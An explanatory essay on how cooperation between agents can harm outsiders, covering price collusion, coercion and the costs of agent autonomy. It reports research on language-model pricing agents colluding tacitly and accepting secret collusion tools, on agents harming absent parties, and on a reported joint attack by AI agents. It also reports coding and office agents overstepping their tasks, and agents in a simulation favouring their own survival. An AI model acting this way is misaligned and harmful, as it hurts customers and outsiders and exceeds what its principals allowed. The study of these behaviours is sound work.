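An agreement can benefit everyone who makes it and still harm others. Norman gave an example on the 1996 panel reported by Doran and colleagues. Air International flies between London and cities in Europe and North America, and GB Airlines flies between London and other British airports. By linking their routes, they can sell trips that neither could sell alone, such as Paris to Edinburgh, with very little investment. But Euro Jet already flies between Paris and Edinburgh, so it now has a new competitor on that route and will probably earn less from it.

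Euro Jet had no say in the agreement and loses money because of it. Travellers had no say either, but they gain a choice of airline. Both effects on outsiders count, so Euro Jet's loss alone doesn't show that the agreement did more harm than good.

### A rival's loss and a customer's loss

Suppose Euro Jet used to have the route to itself. Flying costs the airlines nothing, and the fare is 1 minus the number of trips sold, as in the three-firm market in the previous section. Travellers' surplus is the most they would have paid for their trips minus what they pay. The table shows what happens if the linked airlines compete with Euro Jet as a single seller, and if the two sellers then collude by agreeing to offer fewer seats.

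| | Euro Jet alone | Two sellers compete | Two sellers collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips sold | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Fare | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Euro Jet's profit | 0.250 | 0.111 | 0.125 |
| Linked airlines' profit | – | 0.111 | 0.125 |
| Travellers' surplus | 0.125 | 0.222 | 0.125 |
| Total welfare | 0.375 | 0.444 | 0.375 |

When the two airlines link their routes, Euro Jet loses 0.139. The linked airlines gain 0.111 and travellers gain 0.097, so total welfare rises by 0.069.

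Collusion reverses this gain. The sellers' joint profit rises from 2/9 to 1/4, but travellers' surplus falls from 2/9 to 1/8, a loss 3.5 times as large as the sellers' gain. Total welfare falls from 4/9 to 3/8.

Most of the travellers' loss is a transfer. Those who still fly pay 1/6 more per trip, which moves 0.083 from them to the airlines and leaves the total value unchanged. The total falls because the number of trips drops by 1/6. The travellers who stay at home would have been willing to pay 5/12 on average for trips that cost nothing to provide, so the lost value is 1/6 × 5/12 = 0.069.

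A real agreement can do both good and harm. If Air International and GB Airlines also competed on another route, they could use their partnership to raise fares there. Anyone judging the partnership would then have to weigh that loss against the gain on the Paris–Edinburgh route.

### Sellers that care about each other

Benevolence can produce the same result as collusion. Suppose each of the two competing sellers maximises its own profit plus α times the other's. Each then sells 1/(3 + α) trips, and the fare is

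(1 + α)/(3 + α).

The fare rises from 0.33 when the sellers are selfish to 0.43 at α = 1/2 and 0.50 at α = 1. Two sellers that are fully benevolent to each other charge exactly what a cartel would, without exchanging messages or threats. Whom an agent cares about matters at least as much as how much it cares, because if each seller gave travellers the same weight as the other seller, the fare would fall as α rose, reaching zero at α = 1.

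### Colluding without an agreement

Selfish sellers can also keep fares high if they meet repeatedly. Suppose both sellers limit themselves to 1/4 and earn 0.125 each per month. If one secretly expands to 3/8, it earns 0.141 that month. If the other notices and competes from then on, the cheater earns only 0.111 in each later month. It gains 0.016 once and then loses 0.014 every month, so cheating doesn't pay if the seller values each month at least 9/17 (53%) as much as the month before.

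Sellers can keep prices high without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. This requires each seller to see what the other did and to expect to compete with it again. The theory shows only that high prices can last under these conditions. It doesn't predict whether two pricing programs that start out knowing nothing will come to charge high prices.

In *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether pricing programs would learn to collude. The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error how much profit each price brings in each situation. Given enough time, they kept prices above the competitive level. They had learned to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices, then gradually raising them again over several periods.

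It was unclear whether this result would hold in real markets. Q-learning needs long and costly training, and a competitor can easily exploit a firm that uses it. The result also depends on the details of the algorithm and the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. In the clearest exception, two copies of UCB, an algorithm that favours options it has tried less often, kept prices near the maximum.

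But competition also took a long time to develop. Pairs of algorithms that learned only from their own results typically needed about 600,000 periods to reach competitive prices, or 68 years if they changed prices every hour. Pairs that also used the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned needed fewer than 10,000, or about 14 months at the same rate. So even where standard algorithms eventually compete, customers may pay higher prices for years.

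### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need this training, because they have already learned a good deal about markets before a firm starts using them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 compete for 300 periods in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Both copies set a price in each period. Each received all prices from the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Neither had information about how demand worked or whether its competitor was a computer program, and they could communicate only through their prices.

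Fish and colleagues told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. They tested two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level under both versions, but were much higher under the first, where total profits came close to what a single owner of both firms could earn.

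Their demand formula lets us calculate how this affects customers. A product that costs 1 to make would sell for 1.47 under competition and 1.92 if one owner set both prices. The higher price would raise each firm's profit by about half, and customers would lose about 1.7 for every 1 the firms gained.

The agents' notes suggested that they kept prices up to avoid price wars, which they wrote about more often under the first prompt. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's reasoning with text from other runs that advised against starting a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence than the notes alone, since a model's explanation of its choice may not be the real reason for it.

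GPT-4 is an old model, but Fish and colleagues got similar results with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. They also found high prices when demand varied at random, when one firm's product was better, and when the two firms used different kinds of pricing agent. Other experiments suggest that agents can avoid competition in other ways. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that sold several products divided the market among themselves. Fish and colleagues also report that when Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses, gave agents a way to communicate, the agents used it to collude.

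### How easily does it break down?

Most of these experiments paired an agent with a copy of itself and gave both the same instructions, but real competitors differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced one difference at a time between sellers based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed patient sellers to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted sellers to maximise it over a short one.

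| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| Two models with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A large and a small model, both patient | 21% |
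| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Most of this fits the theory. A short-sighted seller gives little weight to later punishment, so it has more reason to undercut. A seller that can't see its rival's past prices may not notice when the rival undercuts it. A difference in model size didn't help customers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

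Prices probably had more room to rise with three sellers, which would explain the odd-looking 36%. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, a single owner of all the sellers would set prices 31% above the competitive level with two sellers and 46% above it with three. With four or five sellers, the agents found it harder to coordinate.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile under the differences typical of real markets. That seems right for markets with many different sellers, but some of these differences may disappear if competing shops all subscribe to the same pricing service, because they may get the same model, instructions and data.

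The agents' set-up matters as well. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model to set prices:

- One model saw the full record of past prices, including its rival's, and chose a price every period.
- The other saw summaries of its own results. Every 25 periods, it assigned a probability to each possible price, and a simple program then drew prices at random from that list.

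Two copies of the first kept prices high even in the market where the cheaper seller makes all the sales. Two copies of the second quickly brought prices down to the competitive level. In further tests, it made little difference whether the model chose one price or a list of probabilities. Prices fell most when the researchers hid the rival's prices or replaced the full record with a summary. Each of these tests had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

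The agents' notes are consistent with this. The first kind of agent wrote about influencing its rival, for example by avoiding a price war, in 94% of its notes. The second kind did so in 34%, and wrote mostly about which prices had been profitable.

Over 2,000 periods, the second kind of agent earned 71–72% of the combined profit against each of four standard algorithms, mainly by undercutting them while they were still learning. So a firm can have good reason to adopt a language model even if the model never colludes, and customers may benefit at first. The second kind also needs far fewer calls to the model, which makes it attractive for cheap goods. But if calls become cheap enough, firms will have less reason to avoid the first kind, which keeps prices high.

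The first kind did less well against some opponents. One algorithm that learned from its rival's prices stayed just below the language model's price and took 71% of the combined profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped keeping its price high, and both prices fell sharply. A seller that tries to keep prices high risks losing profit to one that undercuts it.

### Evidence from real markets

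Experiments can show that pricing agents are able to keep prices high, but not how often they do so in practice. Firms have begun to use them. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu (Alibaba's second-hand marketplace) have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

The best evidence on prices concerns older algorithms. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany and, according to Keppo and colleagues, found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. This pattern is consistent with weaker competition, because if the software had simply helped each station judge demand better, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too.

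Fish and colleagues report that Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) found faster markup growth among firms that adopted AI pricing than among other firms. This is weaker evidence of collusion, because an algorithm can also raise markups by working out which customers will pay more, and firms that were already raising their markups may have been more likely to adopt AI pricing.

### What competition law covers in late 2026

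Most countries ban price-fixing agreements between competitors, but when competitors use pricing software, it is hard to decide what counts as an agreement. In the United States, the main new ruling is the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, from July 2026. Hotel guests claimed that casino-hotels in Atlantic City had fixed room rates by using the same pricing software. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Third Circuit revived it. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), no federal appeals court had previously let a claim of price-fixing by algorithm get past the dismissal stage.

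Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) lists the allegations that persuaded the court. The guests claim that the hotels gave the software current, non-public data on their prices and occupancy, knew that their competitors did the same, and followed its recommendations at a very high rate. The court decided only that these claims could amount to an illegal agreement if the guests prove them.

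In August 2025 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had upheld the dismissal of a similar case against hotels in Las Vegas. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the allegations and arguments differed, and says the two outcomes leave courts' treatment of such claims uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) finds more agreement between the rulings and says both depended on whether the algorithm pools competitors' non-public information. Holland & Knight (2026) likewise describes an emerging consensus that claims can go ahead if the software pools such data and fail if it doesn't.

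The US Department of Justice has taken the same approach to rental housing. It sued over RealPage's software, which recommends rents to landlords. By September 2026 it had settled with RealPage and four large landlords and had proposed a settlement that would bar a fifth, Pinnacle, from using algorithms that rely on other landlords' sensitive data. The department also says it may bring criminal cases, in which it would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that competitors had made an agreement.

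European law is broader. Mayer Brown explains that the European Commission can act against concerted practices and exchanges of information without having to show a formal agreement. The Commission says it is preparing at least one case about pricing algorithms. In February 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began investigating whether large hotel chains had shared information through a common data provider.

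The experiments by Fish and colleagues differ a lot from all of these cases. The agents pooled no data, made no agreement, and saw only each other's prices, which any customer could see too. Under the test that American courts seem to be adopting, two shops that bought such agents separately would probably have done nothing illegal, even if their customers paid almost as much as they would to a monopoly. European law might prohibit more, but it is doubtful whether agents that only watch public prices are exchanging information in the legal sense.

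The shops might not know that their agents were keeping prices high. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no, although a version of the same model had kept prices high in their experiments. Regulators would struggle to solve the problem by banning certain instructions, because harmless-looking phrases had a large effect on prices. Bichler and colleagues add that an inspector who looked only at the prompt and the model would miss the effect of the information the agent receives.

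Limiting that information might be more effective, since prices fell when agents couldn't see what their rivals charged. But customers need to see prices to compare them, so hiding prices from everyone could weaken competition. Having enough sellers in a market avoids this problem. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, adding a fifth seller removed almost all of the price increase.

The law can also apply to agreements meant to protect outsiders. In September 2026, subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the development of AI. According to Legal 500, the subscribers cite a public call for "coordinated pacing" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and say that executives at the other companies endorsed it. They accept that AI may carry safety risks. If the companies did agree to slow down,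 customers would get better models later, but people who might have been harmed by unsafe models could be better off. Anyone judging the agreement would have to weigh the interests of both groups of outsiders.

### Exclusion and coercion

Collusion is one way cooperation can harm outsiders. In 2020 a group of researchers proposed a field called Cooperative AI, which aims to make machines and people better at cooperating. They also warned that agents that cooperate better may do more harm to those they exclude. For example, criminals benefit from reputation systems that let them trust each other, and interest groups can work together to take wealth from the rest of society without producing anything.

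The researchers also warned that many skills are as useful for coercion as for cooperation. An agent that understands what others want can find a deal that suits them or find their weak points. An agent that can tell whether others are honest may also learn to deceive them.

The ability to make binding commitments is another such skill. Suppose robot A can obstruct a corridor, which would make A lose 1 point and robot B lose 5. A demands 3 points from B to stay out of the way. If A can't bind itself, B can safely refuse, because A would only lose by carrying out its threat. If A can bind itself, B is better off giving up 3 points than losing 5. But A could also use this ability to promise B a fair exchange of blocks.

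The researchers suggest that joint commitments, such as contracts, may favour cooperation over coercion. In the corridor, for example, if a commitment took effect only when both robots signed it, they could still agree to trade blocks, but B would never sign A's threat.

They hypothesize that large gains in cooperative skill, if widely shared, will usually make people better off overall, and they don't conclude that research on cooperation should stop. They give three reasons for the hypothesis. First, cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to others is a side effect that occurs only sometimes. Second, gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, much as two chess players who both train harder stay evenly matched. Third, in both biology and history, large cooperative groups seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

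The researchers say the second reason works best when coercion only transfers wealth. If B in the corridor example had bound itself never to pay, and A had bound itself to carry out its threat, A would block the corridor and the two would lose 6 between them, so equal skill would have made both worse off. They reply that deterrence often prevents this, and point out that states with nuclear weapons have been much more careful with each other.

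A lot also depends on the words "widely shared". When the two airlines collude, travellers lose 0.097 and the airlines gain 0.028. Acting as one group, travellers could pay the airlines 0.05 to keep competing, and both sides would be better off than under collusion. But thousands of strangers would have to organise this, and each would prefer to let the others pay. Paying the airlines would also reward them for threatening to collude. Sellers are few and meet every day, so if everyone became better at cooperating, sellers might benefit long before their customers did.

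Some outsiders harmed by cooperation cannot bargain because they don't know it is happening. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that about 44% of the favours language-model agents did for each other, on tasks designed to make harm possible, hurt an absent party. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had jointly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Better bargaining skills would not have protected the outsiders in either case, because nobody had consulted them.

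## Does more autonomy make cooperation safer or more costly?

A cooperating agent may be free to refuse, to plan its own part of the work, and to decide what a request means. These freedoms differ in which harms they protect against and which they create, so it helps to consider them separately.

### The freedom to refuse

A simple argument suggests that voluntary cooperation can't hurt the agents that take part. Suppose an agent would earn s by working alone and v by cooperating. If v is at least s, it agrees and earns v. Otherwise it refuses and earns s. Either way, it earns at least s. Economists call the condition v ≥ s a participation constraint.

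The argument depends on the agent being able to predict v. An agent that often misjudges offers can do worse than one that must work alone. Suppose an agent gets 100 offers of joint work, of which ten would leave it 4 better off than working alone and ninety would leave it 4 worse off. If it judges each offer correctly 80% of the time, it accepts 8 good offers and 18 bad ones. It gains 32 and loses 72, which leaves it 40 worse off than if it had always worked alone. If half the offers had been good, the same accuracy would have left it 120 better off.

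An agent can gain more from being allowed to quit a job than from being allowed to refuse one. If it notices a bad job a tenth of the way through and quits, it loses only 7.2 on the bad jobs and finishes 24.8 ahead.

An agent that can refuse offers to cooperate may protect itself, but even perfect judgment on its part doesn't protect outsiders, who get no offer to refuse. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), competing language models could accept or decline two secret tools for colluding. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted every offer, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every one, and Claude models refused them all. Models did not always use the tools they accepted, and GPT-4.1 activated one tool 30% of the time and the other 3%. All of these models were free to refuse, so the other competitors' safety depended on which model they faced.

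The argument also treats s as fixed, but other agents can lower it by cooperating. In the airline example, Euro Jet lost more than half its profit when two other airlines linked their routes. If those airlines now propose to collude, Euro Jet earns more by accepting than by refusing, but still only half of what it earned before the other two began to cooperate.

### The freedom to plan

Agents that have agreed to cooperate may still want to plan their own work. Suppose agent A has tasks 1 and 2, and agent B has tasks 3 and 4. Task 1 must come before task 3, and task 4 before task 2. Each task takes an hour, and each agent does one task at a time in its planned order.

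| A's order | B's order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 4, then 3 | Finished after 2 hours |
| 1, then 2 | 3, then 4 | Finished after 4 hours |
| 2, then 1 | 4, then 3 | Finished after 4 hours |
| 2, then 1 | 3, then 4 | Deadlock |

In the last row, A plans to do task 2 before task 1, and B plans to do task 3 before task 4. But task 2 has to wait for task 4, and task 3 has to wait for task 1. Each plan is sound by itself, but together they leave each agent waiting for the other, so no task can start.

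Requiring A to do task 1 before task 2 is enough to prevent this. The constraint eliminates the last two rows, so B can plan as it likes. The agents don't have to exchange plans or even know about each other.

However, the constraint rules out an order that would have been harmless whenever B started with task 4. It prevents deadlock, but B may still start with task 3, and the work then takes 4 hours instead of 2. Researchers at Delft University of Technology measure this loss by the price of autonomy, which is the cost of what self-interested agents achieve under such constraints divided by the lowest possible cost. If cost means finishing time, the price here is 2 in the worst case. A second constraint, on B, would guarantee the 2-hour result but leave neither agent any choice.

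The designer also has to decide which agent to constrain. Suppose doing task 1 first would add 30 minutes to A's driving, while doing task 4 first would add only 10 minutes to B's. Constraining either agent prevents deadlock, but constraining A adds three times as much driving. If only the agents know these times, the designer can easily constrain the wrong one.

In *Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning with an Application in Logistics*, Valk, de Weerdt and Witteveen (2004) treat the agents' freedom to plan as something a coordination method must respect. *Coordinating Autonomous Planning and Scheduling* (Yadati Narasimha, 2013) shows why companies might insist on that freedom. In its example, eight transport companies carry crude oil from a drilling rig to three refineries and bring diesel back. A lorry company plans to move the diesel first, a shipping company plans to move the crude oil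 first, and the two plans deadlock. The companies have other commitments and private information, so they won't accept a central plan or report their own plans to a coordinator.

Five constraints, set before anyone starts planning, rule out every deadlock in this example. They leave three of the eight companies free to choose the order of their tasks, whereas a central plan would fix the order for all eight. But these constraints cover only the order of tasks, so the companies need further constraints on their schedules once travel times and numbers of vehicles matter.

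Fewer constraints leave agents more freedom, but finding the smallest sufficient set is extremely hard. Yadati Narasimha cites a proof that the general problem is Σp2-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. Even checking that a given set is sufficient can be hard, because it requires ruling out deadlock for every combination of plans the agents might choose. If each company can choose between two orders, eight companies have 256 combinations and twenty have more than a million. In a Delft thesis, Pijper found similar difficulty for tasks with preconditions and effects.

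Designers therefore use faster methods that may add more constraints than necessary. *Plan coordination mechanisms and the price of autonomy* (2008) reports that one such algorithm comes close to the best solution on some kinds of problems but performs very badly on others.

Freedom to plan does much less harm when the tasks depend on each other in only one direction. If task 1 must precede task 3 but task 2 doesn't need task 4, no combination of plans leads to deadlock. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (2026) estimates how much work needs no coordination. It classifies 48 of 65 business workflows (74%) as monotonic, which roughly means that later information can add to a result but never overturn it. It classifies 42% of 13,417 tasks from a database of occupations the same way. The paper concludes that 24% to 57% of spending on coordination is unnecessary for correct results, though some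 of that spending may still save time.

### The freedom to interpret

An agent that accepts a task also has to decide what the task is. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) distinguishes five levels of help by how far the helper departs from the request. Suppose robot A is putting up a panel and asks robot B to fetch a box of screws from shelf 3.

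| Level of help | What B does | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Fetches the screws | They are the wrong size for the panel |
| Over-help | Fetches the screws and puts up the panel | A third robot was already on its way to do that |
| Critical help | Brings bolts from a nearer shelf | The bolts don't hold |
| Critical over-help | Brings bolts and puts up the panel with them | A has to take the panel down again |
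| Hyper-critical help | Takes A to a charger because its battery is low | A misses its deadline for the panel |

A helper that does exactly what it is asked fails when the request is mistaken, and Falcone and Castelfranchi think a real collaborator should notice the mistake. But a helper that departs from the request can upset the rest of the plan, because it may know only part of it. It can duplicate or obstruct another agent's work, or be wrong about what its own action will achieve. It may also exceed its role, so that the client objects even to a good result. Falcone and Castelfranchi call these disputes collaborative conflicts because they arise from the helper's wish to help more.

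Language-model agents over-help in much the same way. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated offices, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 23 permanent email filters when asked for a one-time clean-up. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose task was to lock down sensitive files, also cut off public access to a blog draft that its owner had shared on purpose. These are single cases, so they don't show how often agents over-help.

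*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) measured how often coding agents took actions nobody had asked for, such as deleting unrelated files. Each task came in two versions, only one of which stated what the agent had permission to do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, overstepped in 17.1% of cases without this statement and in none with it. Removing the statement raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points on every model compared.

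A clear statement of scope therefore seems to prevent a lot of over-help. But Qu and colleagues caution that when the prompt spells out the limits, an agent can match its actions to that text, so a perfect score doesn't show that it would recognise unwritten limits.

Limits can also protect people other than the client. In the experiments by Choudhury and colleagues, helpers who were told to keep to their own tasks stopped doing the favours that harmed absent parties.

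Banning all uninvited help would waste some good ideas. Suppose an extra step saves the client 3 if the helper has understood the client's wishes and costs the client 12 if it hasn't. If the helper is right with probability p, acting without asking is worth

3p − 12(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above 80%. Asking first costs 1 and avoids the mistake, so it is worth 3p − 1. Comparing these values, the helper should stick to the literal request if p is below 1/3, ask if p is between 1/3 and 11/12, and act on its own only if p is higher still.

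This rule works only if the helper can estimate how reliable its guesses are. In *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy*, Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022) built a robot that learned how much to rely on its own reading of the user. They report that users stayed highly satisfied even as the robot gradually got worse at reading them.

### Language models that organise themselves

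Recent experiments have given teams of language models more say over how they organise themselves. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) compared four arrangements for eight copies of GPT-4.1 mini working on difficult business tasks. Another language model scored the results from 0.25 to 1.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the roles | What each agent can see | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for everyone | The coordinator's plan | 0.640 |
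| Fixed order | Each agent, when its turn comes | All finished work so far | 0.724 |
| Announced intentions | Each agent, after a first round of proposals | What the others intend to do | 0.510 |
| Fully free | All agents at once | Roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 |

Fully free agents often picked the same role because none could see what the others were choosing. One rule, the fixed order, solved this problem. It also scored higher than a coordinator in teams of 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.875 against 0.767), DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 against 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 against 0.713).

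Dochkina concludes that agents do best with a little structure and free choice of roles. But the arrangement that did best also gave them the most useful information. They might have done just as well working in the same order with assigned roles, but the four arrangements did not include that combination. Working in turn is also slow, since a team of 16 has to wait for each agent to finish.

A separate test compared free and fixed roles more directly. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher with free roles than with fixed ones (0.594 against 0.574), but teams of GLM-5 scored lower (0.519 against 0.574). Dochkina takes this as evidence that only strong models benefit from organising themselves. Two models are too few to establish a threshold of model strength, and all the tasks were artificial.

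Agents in the fixed order could also sit out a task. Claude agents did so 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 agents 0.8%. In a team of 256 copies of GPT-4.1 mini, about 45% of the agents chose to stay idle. The team scored no lower than a team of 64, so letting its agents refuse avoided unnecessary work.

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four models no roles or leader. The models discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks.

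| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team told who is strongest | Same, but agents may abstain | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general exams) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 88 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 81 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 56 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 31 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 73 | 79 |

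Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell short of their expert by 6.3% to 41.1%. These figures compare the second column with the last, so the "expert" is whichever model was right on each question. Compared with the best single model, the teams were one or two points behind on three benchmarks and half a point behind on another, which could easily be chance. Only the loss in mathematics is large. Teams told which member was strongest on each question beat the best single model on four benchmarks, but a real team would rarely have that information. Letting agents abstain lowered the score on four of the five benchmarks, by at most five points.

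Clearer evidence comes from tasks where one agent really did know more. In one task, teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a shipwreck, and one agent on each team had the US Coast Guard's reasoning about each item. The teams' error was 56% larger than that agent's error when the others didn't know who the expert was, and 59% larger when they did. In similar tasks, teams did worse the more their non-experts proposed compromises between the expert's view and their own. Larger teams also did worse.

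The same habit protected teams against sabotage. When one agent tried to push the team towards the worst possible ranking, the result hardly changed. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them compromise, but they did not test this.

Results from other experiments are mixed on how much freedom agents can handle. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) finds that language-model teams without a hierarchy do better on reasoning tasks than teams with one. In *Tool-RoCo* (2025), models controlling robots could call in partners and release them. The models called in partners readily but did not release them as readily, and the paper concludes that current models don't organise themselves well enough for this kind of work.

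### What self-interested and benevolent agents do with their freedom

The effect of autonomy also depends on agents' goals. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested this with language-model agents that shared a lake and could vote to remove a member when the lake could no longer support them all. Seven of the eight models favoured their own survival over another agent's.

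The researchers then added notes to the prompt. A note about duty to the community made agents about 36 percentage points more willing to be removed themselves, but only 6 points more willing to remove someone else. A note telling them to act in their own interest made them 14 points less willing to be removed and 13 points more willing to remove another agent. When removal meant death, 91% accepted their own removal after the community note and 2.5% after the self-interest note. Explaining the rules or the lake's limits had little effect. The agents had the same vote throughout, so whether it protected them depended on whether they wanted to protect themselves.

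The same is true of the freedom to refuse a favour. The participation constraint doesn't protect a robot that is benevolent enough to pass a block for nothing in return, because it accepts offers that leave it worse off.

Outsiders, by contrast, are safer when benevolent agents can refuse. Take the earlier exchange of blocks, which gains two robots 1 each and costs a third robot 4. A self-interested robot agrees. A robot that gives both of the others a weight of α values the exchange at

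1 + α(1 − 4) = 1 − 3α,

so it refuses if α is above 1/3. One refusal is enough to stop the exchange. But the robot must know about the third robot and care about it, and a robot that cares only about its partner will agree.

In planning, benevolence helps if agents know what the others are waiting for. Suppose A prefers to start with task 2 and B with task 3, each for its own convenience. If they are self-interested, each may wait for the other to give way, leaving both deadlocked. Benevolent agents that know about the dependencies would start with tasks 1 and 4, which the other needs, and finish in 2 hours. Without that knowledge, they can deadlock just as selfish agents do. Constraints set in advance work for both kinds of agent because they don't depend on the agents' motives or knowledge.

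A benevolent agent tends to do more than the client wanted, while a self-interested one tends to do less. Asked to fetch screws, a benevolent robot may put up the whole panel, and a self-interested one may bring whatever box is nearest. A more detailed request limits both, but it also stops the benevolent robot from bringing better screws if it finds some. Falcone and Castelfranchi suggest that clients should trust an agent with some parts of a task and not others. For example, a client could let a robot choose the route to the shelf but require it to ask before bringing anything other than the screws.

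## How can an agent tell whether to cooperate?

An agent that is free to offer or refuse help needs some way of telling which favours are worth doing. It can compare their expected benefits and costs. Suppose a partner needs help with probability p, help saves it b minutes if it does, and helping takes c minutes whether the partner needed it or not. Helping without asking then gains the group

pb − c

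minutes on average. If asking first takes k minutes and always gets a true answer, the agent helps only when the partner needs it, and the gain is

p(b − c) − k.

Suppose help takes 4 minutes and has a 0.6 probability of saving 10 minutes, and otherwise saves nothing. Helping without asking gains 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2 minutes on average. If the agent asks first, it can help only when help would save time, gaining 10 − 4 = 6 minutes in those cases. If asking takes 1 minute, the average gain is 0.6 × 6 − 1 = 2.6 minutes, so the agent should ask. If asking takes 2 minutes, the average gain is only 1.6 minutes, so the agent should help without asking.

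A question is useful here because it avoids wasted help. Unasked help wastes 4 minutes four times in ten, or 1.6 minutes on average, so a question is worth asking only if it takes less time than that. The best choice also depends on how likely the partner is to need help:

| Time to ask | Leave the partner alone if p is | Ask first if p is | Help without asking if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | below 17% | 17% to 75% | above 75% |
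| 2 minutes | below 33% | 33% to 50% | above 50% |
| More than 2.4 minutes | below 40% | – | above 40% |

Asking also protects an agent that has misjudged p. If the true probability is 0.3 instead of 0.6, unasked help loses 1 minute on average, while asking a one-minute question still gains 0.8 minutes and asking a two-minute question loses only 0.2. So an agent that doubts its estimate may do better to ask, even when it calculates a slightly higher expected gain from helping at once.

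These gains are for the group as a whole, but the helper loses 4 minutes each time. Unless it expects something in return, it helps unasked only if its benevolence weight is above 4/6, or 2/3.

### Guessing what a partner is doing

Whether a partner needs help usually depends on its plans, which the helper may not know. *Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative Planning* (Kamar, Gal and Grosz, 2009) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who are cooking dinner together. Alice learns that a guest is allergic to mushrooms. She thinks there is a 70% chance Bob is making mushroom puffs and a 30% chance he is making a salad. If making the puffs would waste 20 minutes of Bob's time, a warning saves 14 minutes on average, so she should go and find him unless that would take longer.

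Earlier models of teamwork often used fixed rules, such as telling the whole group whenever a goal turned out to be impossible, without accounting for the resources the message used. In Kamar and colleagues' model, the agent instead lists the ways its partner might do each part of the job, assigns each a probability, and compares the group's expected result with and without its help. It evaluates a warning the same way, by predicting how the partner would change its plan in response. A question isn't worth asking if no possible answer would change the agent's own plan, so the agent considers each answer first.

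Helping takes the helper's time and may require others to revise their plans. *Managing Helpful Behavior in Collaborative Activities of Heterogeneous Agent Groups* also accounts for the disruption caused by interrupting them.

Kamar and colleagues tested their method in Colored Trails, a board game in which a player gives up a chip of the right colour to enter each square. Two computer players each earned 100 points for the main goal and 10 for each smaller one, and each player's score also depended on the other's. Only one player, the observer, could see the traps on the board, but it could not see its partner's chips. The observer could give its partner chips or warn it about traps, and the partner could ask about traps. The researchers averaged the scores over 500 games.

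Calculated gifts led to higher scores than random gifts or no gifts when the observer knew which chips its partner had. But when the observer was very uncertain about its partner's chips, calculated gifts were significantly better than no gifts at only one of the costs tested. Calculated warnings and questions did at least as well as always warning or never communicating. Warnings worked best when the observer had a good idea of its partner's chips, and questions did at least as well as anything else when traps were common.

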